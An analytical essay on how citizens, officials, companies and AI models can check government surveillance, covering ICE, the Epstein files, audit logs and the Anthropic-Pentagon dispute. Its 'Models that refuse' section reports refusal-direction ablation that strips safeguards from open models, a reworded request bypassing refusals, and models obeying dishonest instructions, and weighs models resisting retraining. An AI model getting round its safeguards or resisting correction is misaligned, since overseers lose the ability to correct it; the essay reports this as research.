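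A state has to delete its records before a hostile government takes power. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance blew up part of Amsterdam's population registry, which had supplied the lists used in round-ups. The attack destroyed only about 15 percent of the records, and the occupiers executed twelve people for it.

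## Can citizens use AI and stronger disclosure rules to watch the state?

Most legal limits on surveillance would not survive a hostile government. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the scientist and novelist David Brin proposed instead to let cameras spread and make sure the public can watch the government as closely as the government watches the public.

### Two cities with the same cameras

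The book's opening chapter, Brin's *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities where cameras on every lamp post have almost ended street crime. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can call up any camera in town, including those in police headquarters. An officer in this second city arrests a teenage shoplifter very carefully because she knows strangers are watching.

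Brin thinks these two cities are the only options. He argues that cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper, so a ban would leave them in the hands of the rich and powerful, who would use them in secret. He thinks the only choice left is who may look through them, and he wants everyone to be able to, because leaders make terrible mistakes when nobody can criticise them, and they avoid criticism whenever they can.

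David Brin was right that cameras would spread, but he expected too much of them. He reported that crime near the cameras in the English town of King's Lynn fell to a seventieth of its old level, whereas the review by Piza and colleagues put the typical fall at about 13 percent. His claim that nobody can hold surveillance back is also too strong, since Google can no longer answer geofence warrants after moving location records onto people's phones.

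In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) gave that name to the practice of watching the powerful from below. The word combines the French for "under" and "watch". Steve Mann, an engineer who builds wearable computers, had gone with his students into shops that filmed their customers, and they filmed the shops in return. Staff often reacted when they could see the camera.

George Holliday's 1991 video of Los Angeles police beating Rodney King is a well-known example of citizens recording the state. A state jury convicted none of the officers, though a federal jury later convicted two. A phone video achieved more in 2020, after Minneapolis police had announced that George Floyd died after a "medical incident". The video, recorded by a 17-year-old, showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury convicted the officer of murder.

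### What can a citizen do with what she sees?

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, argues that mutual disclosure fails when one side has more power than the other. A police officer who reads your identity card can search databases for your name, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. Reading the officer's card gives you no comparable power.

Schneier compares power to an exponent on the value of information. Suppose that learning $x$ units about someone is worth $x^k$, where $k$ is 1 for a citizen and 2 for the state. If each learns 10 units about the other, the information is worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the state. If AI then doubles what both can learn, the figures become 20 and 400, so the citizen falls further behind despite learning twice as much. The numbers are invented, but anyone who hopes that giving AI to everybody will even things out has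 to answer this objection.

Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that unequal power is an old problem, which open societies have handled by setting elites against each other and letting people pool their strength in organisations. He argues that the powerful are best at exploiting secrecy, so it would make the inequality worse. He compares an open society to a restaurant where diners seldom eavesdrop because others would catch them. If paper screens separated the tables, a snoop could listen unseen.

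Brin and Schneier disagree less than it seems. Both want cameras trained on the police, and Schneier cites a murder suspect whose secret recording of his interrogation contradicted a detective's sworn testimony. But Schneier doesn't accept that citizens must be equally open in return. Brin objects that if only the powerful must be open, somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and the powerful will make that decision. This worry is fair for rich businessmen or campaign groups but much weaker for a police force, which clearly counts as powerful.

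The American immigration crackdown has tested both positions. *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes a therapist in Portland, Maine, who stopped in January to watch masked agents for a few minutes from at least ten feet away. Hours later, a man who said he was from the Department of Homeland Security phoned the therapist's spouse and said that people who did such things were going on a domestic terrorist watch list. In March, a border officer asked the couple about the car from that morning, although they were travelling in another one. The therapist is now too scared to observe agents again. The department declined to comment on the couple's account and denies having a database of domestic terrorists. But ICE's acting director told members of Congress in April that the agency keeps official records on people it encountered and did not arrest.

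Many prosecutions of observers have ended in dismissal or acquittal, though Brin overstated this when he claimed that judges throw out arrests of people who film the police "every time". *ICE Smacked Down by Judge After Agents Tracked Down Critic* (Walker, 2026) reports a September ruling that ICE had probably violated a critic's right to free speech. Other lawsuits continue over secret files on people who document ICE operations (Wilkins (2026), *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*) and grand jury subpoenas to identify anonymous critics (Common Dreams (2026), *ACLU Sues Over Secretive Trump Administration Effort to 'Unmask' Online ICE Critics*). The courts still restrain the agency, but a ruling months later may not bring back an observer who has already given up.

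Brin's open city also needs people to look at the pictures, just as the Stasi needed people to steam open the letters. When Switch, an online journal at San José State University, asked him who would find the time, he suggested that people might join groups that hire others to do it. AI can now do part of the work of reviewing the pictures.

### Three million pages about Jeffrey Epstein

The largest test so far of whether citizens can use AI and disclosure rules to watch the state is the release of the US government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A November 2025 law ordered the release, and by 30 January 2026 the Department of Justice had published nearly 3.5 million pages. Two weeks later, about 24 New York Times journalists had reviewed some 3 percent of them, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. At that pace, they would have needed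 more than a year to review them all.

The New York Times built an AI agent that answers reporters' questions about the Epstein files and cites the documents it relies on. Reporters treat its answers as leads and check each one against the original documents. The Reuters Institute found similar caution at other newspapers. One of the BBC's biggest stories, though, came from a radio listener who searched the files for initials and shortened names, which anyone can do without AI. She found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while he was a British trade envoy. Police arrested him in February on suspicion of misconduct in public office. He has denied wrongdoing.

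Reporters at NPR also used the serial numbers on the pages to work out that the Justice Department had withheld what appeared to be more than 50 pages of FBI interviews and notes about a woman's accusation against President Trump, Michigan Public reported. Trump has denied wrongdoing in connection with Epstein. WBUR's *Justice Department publishes some missing Epstein files related to Trump* (2026) reports that the department then published some of the missing files, but The Daily Beast's *DOJ is Hiding Trove of Documents About Trump's 13-Year-Old Accuser* reports that 37 pages were still missing. In June the department said it had released everything the law required, while CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?* identified numerous gaps. AI may have created some of them. Phang (2026), a lawyer and broadcaster who is suing over the files, says the government has admitted using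 AI software to redact and withhold documents.

Members of the public made worse mistakes than the newspapers did. Some asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to unblur photographs. CP24 (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat counted 31 such requests in a week, 27 of which produced a fake face. Seven faked images linking politicians to Epstein drew more than 21 million views on X, according to AFP's *AI, manipulated images falsely link some US politicians with Epstein* (2026). The government's errors hurt people more directly, because the release included the names and photographs of some of Epstein's victims.

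### Receipts and contracts

Spending records suit software better than emails do, because prices are easy to compare. In 2016 a group of Brazilian volunteers built a program called Rosie to flag unusual expense claims by members of Congress, such as very expensive meals. An unusual claim is not proof of fraud, so people checked the results before complaining to the lower house. The complaints led to few repayments, and the team instead had Rosie tweet questions to politicians about their receipts.

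Ukraine has published most public contracts online since 2016, and the local branch of Transparency International trained software to pick out suspicious tenders. But the software could not check what the government withheld, and after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 the defence ministry no longer had to publish its contracts. In January 2023 a journalist revealed that the ministry was paying 17 hryvnias each for eggs that cost about 7 in Kyiv's shops. A deputy minister resigned, and parliament soon made the ministry publish the prices of non-lethal supplies. The leak led to more disclosure even during a war, but in a country where parliament and the press could still embarrass a minister.

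Public records can also expose false claims about savings. In February 2025 Elon Musk's cost-cutting team listed $8 billion saved on one cancelled ICE contract. Reporters checked the federal contracts database and found that the contract was worth $8 million, and the team corrected the figure.

### Naming masked agents

ICE agents have hidden their faces so often that masks have become a point of conflict in Congress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Masks emerge as symbol of Trump's ICE crackdown* (2026). Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist in the Netherlands, runs a site called ICE List that names them. Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* explains that if a video shows at least 35 percent of an agent's face, an AI model guesses the rest. Volunteers then run the generated image through PimEyes, a search engine for faces. Skinner says about 60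 percent of the results are wrong, so volunteers check them before the site publishes a name. When Ng wrote, the group had identified at least 20 masked officials.

The volunteers have to catch nearly all the wrong names. Suppose 100 searches produce 40 right names and 60 wrong ones. If the volunteers keep every right name and catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, they publish 46 names, 6 of which belong to strangers. To keep strangers below 1 percent of the published names, they would have to catch more than 99 percent of the wrong ones.

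Many people don't check AI output. After an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, users of X asked Grok to "unmask" him, and the resulting picture spread with the name Steve Grove. Two men of that name, a Missouri gun-shop owner and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, received angry messages, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). Reporters, including the Star Tribune's, then identified the agent as a different man.

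The government's tools also make mistakes, with more serious consequences. ICE's face-scanning app searches databases of more than 1.2 billion images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the app gave two wrong names for one detained woman, although ICE calls its results "definitive". Grok's users filled a stranger's Facebook page with abuse, but a false match by ICE can help put someone on a deportation flight, an example of Schneier's exponent.

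In January, someone at the Department of Homeland Security leaked to Skinner the details of about 4,500 staff, more than 200 times the number of officials the AI method had unmasked when Ng wrote. About 2,500 of the leaked names were support staff, according to *'ICE List' doxxing site alleges DHS whistleblower leaked identities of 4,500 agents* (Putman, 2026). *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that Skinner's site went offline hours after he announced that he would publish the names.

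Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed making it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation. Her spokesperson told Ng that she opposes the public using face recognition on ICE officials but supports police using it. Other senators want agents to identify themselves. Rules like Blackburn's would widen the transparency asymmetry. A visible badge number would let people complain about an officer without learning where he lives.

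### Registers of government software

Citizens can examine a government's software only if they know it exists, and several governments now publish registers of it.

| Register | Duty to register | How complete | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Compulsory for central departments since 2024 | 33 entries in January 2025 | Matters exempt from FOI law, such as national security |
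| Netherlands | Voluntary when audited | 5 percent of 433 central government AI systems in 2024 | Whatever an agency chooses not to enter |
| United States | Compulsory each year | 3,611 uses in April 2026, most described in one sentence | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
| Helsinki | The city's own choice | A handful when it opened in 2020 | National government |

The British number is low compared with the 74 AI systems that a National Audit Office survey had counted in use across government in 2023. Even if every entry in the register had been one of those 74, the register would have left out more than half of them. The Dutch figure comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit, whose auditors could question 70 public bodies directly. Both registers have grown since. The Global Observatory's *Political Machines* praises Finland's register for inviting comments from citizens, and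 notes that New Zealand's charter on algorithms has no means of enforcement.

The omissions matter more than the totals, because they cover the agencies best placed to keep a ruler in power. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness. It sets up a public database of high-risk systems, but those used in policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see.

A register entry can also be accurate but useless. A one-sentence entry would not have revealed the flaws in an AI tool that Musk's team used in 2025 to pick veterans' contracts for cancellation. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts of the tool, which read only the first few pages of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth $35,000.

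Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that access to a government system's code may not be enough to reveal its problems. The scheme sent false debt notices to people on welfare, and the government eventually agreed to a settlement of A$1.8 billion. Critics understood early on that it guessed people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, but the public did not know that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that this method was unlawful. A good register of government algorithms would therefore include each system's legal advice and error rate.

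### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

NPR could find the gap in the Epstein files because the pages were numbered. Cryptography can similarly make missing entries in a log of official searches detectable, even while the log stays secret.

1. Each time an officer queries the system, the software records the time, the officer, the question and the reason given, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs this entry through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows how to recover the text from a good hash or to find two texts that share one, and the random number stops anyone from guessing the entry.
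3. The software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until a single hash stands for the whole day.
4. The agency publishes that hash somewhere it can't later alter, such as a newspaper. The company Surety has published hashes in the New York Times since 1995 to prove the age of its customers' documents.
5. Months later, an auditor with clearance asks for an entry. The agency supplies it with the few other hashes needed to recompute the published one. If the result matches, nobody has changed the entry.

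With four entries $e_1$ to $e_4$, a hash function $H$, and $h_i = H(e_i)$, the agency publishes

$$R = H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$$

To check $e_3$, the auditor needs only $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$. In a log of a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to check any one entry. If an agency deletes an awkward search, it can no longer produce a log that gives $R$.

Public logs already work on a large scale for website security certificates. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates, which someone used to intercept the Gmail traffic of perhaps 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Google then designed the logs, and its browser now rejects new certificates without proof of logging. "Practical Accountability of Secret Processes" (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a similar system for secret surveillance orders, in which judges would post cryptographic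 commitments that the public could later check.

A matching hash proves that an entry has not changed since the day of publication, but not that the entry was true, that the log is complete, or that the search was lawful. 404 Media learned of the Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion because the officer typed that reason into a log, and a more careful officer could have typed "missing person". A search of a copy of the database on another machine would leave no entry. A court could refuse evidence that came without a logged search, as the browser refuses unlogged certificates, but parallel construction would let police get around that rule.

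A government that wants to be rid of such a log can stop publishing the hashes, but the gap would be obvious the next day. It is more likely to succeed if it keeps publishing them and refuses to let anyone open the log.

### Auditors with their own AI

Somebody also has to read the log. The FBI reported up to 3.4 million searches for Americans in its Section 702 data in 2021. Checking that many at ten minutes each would have taken about 280 people working full time for a year. Auditors usually take a sample, which finds common abuses but is likely to miss rare ones. If a ruler needed only one search on one rival, a random sample of 1,000 of that year's searches would have had about a 0.03 percent chance of including it. An AI model could read every entry and pass the strange ones to a person.

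In Brazil, auditors at the Federal Court of Accounts already use an AI program called Alice, which reads new public tenders every day and alerts them to likely irregularities. Sanders and Schneier, in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security), want legislators to use AI too, provided it strengthens individual members instead of their party leaders. They report that a fifth of American state legislative staff were already using it by the end of 2024.

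Access to government information matters more than software. The Dutch auditors found the missing 95 percent by asking, and the members of Congress who didn't know how the military used AI in Iran lacked information, not computing power. An inspector with AI but no clearance can only search what the agency chooses to release. An inspector with clearance should use a different model from the agency's, because the same model would probably miss the same things.

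Rulers can remove inspectors more easily than they can remove cameras. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed the bulk phone records programme, and left it without a quorum. No AI tool would have protected the members from removal. An auditor who reports to several authorities, such as both parties in a legislature and a court, is harder to silence because a ruler has to overcome all of them.

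### Publishing by default, and what it costs

Under a stricter rule, officials would have to publish everything unless they could justify withholding it. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (Montenegro, 2026) proposes a system that makes government actions public and citizens' data private by default, and shows every public payment in real time. So far only simulations support the design. Estonia has put a small part of the idea into practice. Its citizens can see online which agencies have looked up their data, although the state can hide searches made for criminal investigations.

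There are three main arguments against openness. Security is the strongest and the easiest to abuse. In 2022 a British official accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked for refuge, many of whom the Taliban might have killed. From September 2023 to July 2025 a court order kept both the leak and the order itself secret, while the government spent hundreds of millions of pounds on moving people to Britain without telling Parliament as a whole. The government was plainly right to hide the names, but hiding the scheme's cost for so long was much harder to justify. Governments could usually publish budgets, error rates and numbers of searches without revealing whom they are watching.

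Officials may also stop speaking frankly. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to compare what members said before and after the change. Less experienced members came better prepared and talked more about data, but became less willing to debate. The researchers judged the overall effect positive. A five-year delay keeps some of that benefit and protects most current negotiations, but it would be far too long to help citizens stop a government that is dismantling elections.

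The third drawback is harassment. ICE says its agents and their families face attacks, and Ng notes that a name alone is enough to buy most Americans' personal information. Laperruque told Ng that stronger data protection for everyone would protect officers better than masks or a ban on naming them. Such protection would also make it harder for ICE to buy the public's data.

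## Can officials, companies, AI models and dissidents refuse to cooperate?

A government that has dismissed its inspectors still needs people to carry out its orders. In 1741 the philosopher David Hume wrote that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards by their opinion of him. In 1942 the Nazi-backed government of occupied Norway ordered the country's teachers into a union it controlled, and most refused in writing. The police arrested about a thousand and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic. But the schools could not run without the teachers, and the government gave up the plan.

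Refusal works better when the ruler needs more people. Suppose he can ask 20 people to do a job, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. His chance of finding enough people is about one in 400 if the job takes ten of them, but 99 percent if it takes only one. AI can turn jobs that took many people into jobs that take one or two. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that automated weapons would remove soldiers' ability to refuse unlawful orders. Software that compiles lists of suspects likewise removes the clerks who might have left some names off.

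### Officials who resign, leak or delay

In April 2025 the US tax agency agreed to share taxpayers' data with ICE. Melanie Krause, its acting head, resigned, but the agency handed over taxpayers' addresses anyway. Two months earlier, the Justice Department had told prosecutors to drop a corruption case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. At least seven of them resigned, and the department found someone else to sign the request. The resignations still had some effect, because one prosecutor alleged that the mayor's lawyers had offered help with immigration enforcement in return, which they denied. The judge then dismissed the case permanently, so the government could not pressure Adams by threatening to revive it.

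Whistleblower laws are meant to make speaking up less risky. American federal employees punished for reporting lawbreaking can complain to the Office of Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but both belong to the executive branch. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Office and a member of the Board, and the Board later spent about six months without the quorum it needs to decide cases. A February 2026 rule from the government's personnel office makes an estimated 50,000 career officials much easier to dismiss and leaves their own agencies to handle their complaints of reprisal.

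Intelligence staff have weaker protection. They may go to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but giving a secret document to a reporter is a crime, and the law makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Investigators used a print log to trace one such leak to Reality Winner, who was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

Whistleblower laws help an honest official against a bad manager when the agency's leaders want to hear about problems, but they do little against the leaders themselves. A hostile government can also change the law quickly. Within ten weeks of taking office, Hitler's government gave itself the power to dismiss Jewish civil servants and those it considered politically unreliable. Under such a government, officials have a better chance of resisting if many refuse at once, or if one of them leaks without leaving a trace,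 which AI monitoring of staff makes harder.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with its AI model, Claude, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to replace those terms with permission for "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

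Agencies can buy location data without a warrant, so permission for every lawful use could let them read it in bulk with Claude. The company was therefore asking for a limit that Congress had not imposed.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), where he also stressed how much the company already did for the military.

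On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on non-military work. Anthropic's formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. The next day Hegseth's under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

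### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, the government argued instead that a future update might contain sabotage. Lin also struck down the wider boycott, which no statute authorised, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

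On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority applied a law that covers manipulation of a system by "any person", whereas the law in the California case refers to "an adversary". The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. At least one of the refusals happened because the disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

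On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events. According to the passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon acted against the company only when it refused the new term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not reach the question of speech.

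The dates the majority cites are good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but they don't explain why the government went further than ending the contract. Michael's email and Hegseth's contradictory threats are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, so Lin's account of the wider measures is more convincing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive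 rulings since 2018. Meanwhile the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Axios expected the government to appeal against the California ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

CCIA, a trade association of technology firms, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

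### The case against a private veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. His rhetoric reflects a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that a company that forbids surveillance today could later forbid something the public wants, or drop its principles for a larger contract. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Many people who approved of Anthropic's refusal disapproved of Musk's.

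There is also a practical argument, since no commander wants to depend on a company's permission during an attack. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company if it needed an exception. The appeals judges also worried about depending on a supplier that the government distrusts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

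Refusing to sell is much weaker than a veto when the buyer has other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. The democratic argument against refusal also assumes that voters know what the government does with the software, which they usually don't when the work is secret. Congress could settle the matter by banning the use itself. Until it does, a company's refusal at least makes the question public, though the company's board should not have the last word.

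### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. Its statement, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. The contract also lets the Pentagon use the software "for all lawful purposes".

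The surveillance clause in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon at first covered only "private information", which left out data the government buys from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI added wording on 2 March after heavy criticism. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance, including with commercially acquired personal data, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

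On paper, this comes close to the limit that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic, but the clause adds qualifications. It forbids surveillance that is "intentional" and "deliberate", and Tech Policy Press asks what that means for Americans whose records turn up in a large dataset collected for another reason. Section 702 already gathers Americans' messages this way. The clause also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", and the digital rights group EFF objects that the government has long interpreted those laws to permit mass surveillance. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations raised more questions than they answered. OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, so outsiders cannot check whether another clause overrides the published ones.

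Neither company could do much to enforce its terms. Anthropic had no way to see the Pentagon's prompts, and its limits on use were purely contractual. OpenAI says its engineers with security clearances will help the government use the software. They would be better able to notice a breach, but secrecy law would bar them from telling the public.

Finding a substitute for a company that refuses is the easier problem for a hostile government. By late February the Pentagon had signed with xAI and was close to a deal with Google, according to the report that Common Dreams cites. If five companies could do a job and each independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about one time in three. If an open model were good enough, the government could always use that instead. In 2018, Google let its Maven contract lapse after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir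 took over, and the Pentagon later used Maven to choose targets in Iran.

One company's refusal may still change what the others accept. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI added its clause on purchased data only after the dispute had made the gap widely known. These effects depend on the public hearing about the refusal and the government having to care what the public thinks.

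### Surveillance tools for export

Democracies also try to keep surveillance tools away from other governments. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their export controls, added software for breaking into devices and equipment for monitoring internet traffic to its control list. Since 2021 the European Union has required a licence for other surveillance goods if the exporter knows that the buyer may use them for internal repression. In 2019 the United States blacklisted Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and other Chinese firms, which restricts what they can buy from American suppliers but not what they can sell.

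China is not a member of Wassenaar, and it sells a great deal of surveillance technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues found that China exports facial-recognition AI more readily than other countries do, even compared with its record in other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China, particularly in years when they faced unrest at home. These countries showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology.

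Those purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the study can't show whether the software contributed, since a government already dismantling its courts would probably buy cameras anyway. Still, the pattern suggests that a Western embargo would mainly send such buyers to Chinese sellers. Controls on advanced chips are more likely to work because so few companies can make the chips, but face recognition doesn't need them.

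Export rules do not protect people from the government that writes them. In 2025 ICE revived a contract with Paragon, a company founded in Israel whose spyware breaks into phones.

### Models that refuse

If software replaces the officials who might have refused an order, one answer is to build software that refuses illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever controls them and, unlike human henchmen, have no fear of prison. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal is based on the law of agency, which assumes that someone acting for another still has their own duty to obey the law, so that employers can't profit from crimes they delegate. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have the same duty, and argue that governments above all should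 not deploy agents without it.

An agent of this kind would refuse to rig an election count or search a judge's messages without a warrant, but it would read location data that an agency had lawfully bought. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem that an act may be harmless when a person does it and harmful when software does it at enormous speed and scale. A police officer who notices one car outside a mosque does little harm, but a system that records every car outside every mosque does a lot. Rulers can also change the law if they control the legislature, or attach a memo saying that an order is legal if they control the lawyers.

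Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposals against coups rely less on current statutes. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, they include rules that military AI must not attack civilians, several independent approvals for extreme actions, published descriptions of how models should behave, and inspections for hidden loyalties. The proposals also call for several organisations to have powerful AI, so that no small group can use it alone. That makes a coup harder, but it also gives a government other suppliers to turn to when one refuses.

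Today's AI models refuse inconsistently. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people and language models to report die rolls on someone else's behalf. When the instructions were plainly dishonest, the models obeyed much more often than the people did. Cheating at dice is very different from repression, and newer models may behave better, but the result is a reason not to assume that software will refuse orders a human clerk would refuse. Lermen's deanonymisation agents refused at first, but complied when someone reworded the request.

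In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug code for a tool that would monitor Western social media for protests against China and report them to the Chinese authorities. ChatGPT had evidently given some help before the bans. The tool itself appeared to run on an open model from Meta, which Meta could not switch off.

Whoever has a copy of a model can remove its refusals cheaply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed how in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a model reads a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. They compared the average list for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones, and the difference gave them a direction, $\hat r$, of length one. They then removed that component from each list $x$:

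$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

For example, if $x$ is (3, 4) and $\hat r$ is (1, 0), then $x'$ is (0, 4). Removing the component along $\hat r$ almost eliminated refusals in 13 open models and did little damage to their other abilities.

With a closed model, the company decides what the model will refuse to do. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. A government that dislikes such training can refuse to buy the model, because the court counted built-in restrictions as grounds for exclusion. It could also try to force the company to change the model, as Hegseth threatened to do. A model that resisted retraining would be a stronger check on a tyrant, but nobody could correct its mistakes, so AI developers have good reason to train models not to resist. Refusal by AI models can therefore stop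 a rogue official who has only an ordinary login, but not a government that owns the model or can force its owner to cooperate.

### Dissidents under existing autocracies

People already living under a surveillance state can't choose who supplies its software. Anastasopoulos and Lian advise them and their allies abroad to publicise the system's failures, set norms against the worst uses, and resist strategically.

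Publicising failures works best when loyal people are among the victims. In Zhengzhou, depositors' complaints about their red health codes led to a national scandal and the punishment of five officials. Publicising failures is a riskier way to reassure organisers, because a police list can include nearly all of them even if 99 percent of the people on it are wrongly flagged. An organiser needs to know how often the system misses people like her, but publishing that would also show the police what to fix.

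Anastasopoulos and Lian want international red lines against political blacklists, coercive scoring and mass biometric identification without safeguards. They also want human rights bodies to treat surveillance that stops opposition before it forms as an abuse in itself. The European Court of Human Rights took a step in that direction in 2023, when it ruled that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights. Glukhin had protested alone on the Moscow metro in 2019, and the police traced him with facial recognition. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction by the time of the ruling, so it is more useful to protesters in countries still under it.

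Strategic resistance means making automated surveillance harder. Protesters in Hong Kong hid from cameras behind umbrellas and masks and pointed lasers at the lenses, and activists in Moscow painted their faces to confuse facial recognition software. Moscow police detained several of the activists, and in October 2019 Hong Kong's government banned masks at protests. Because a painted face is easy to spot when few people wear one, such tactics protect people only when a large crowd adopts them, and the national security law of 2020 ended Hong Kong's mass protests by threatening long prison terms.

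Circumvention tools, such as virtual private networks (VPNs) that carry traffic past the censors, help people learn what their government hides. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and the others spent little time on foreign political news. When the researchers also encouraged students to read that news for a few months, those students kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government. Demand for these tools can also rise suddenly. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that when China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users installed VPNs to get it back and could then read sites that censors had blocked for years.

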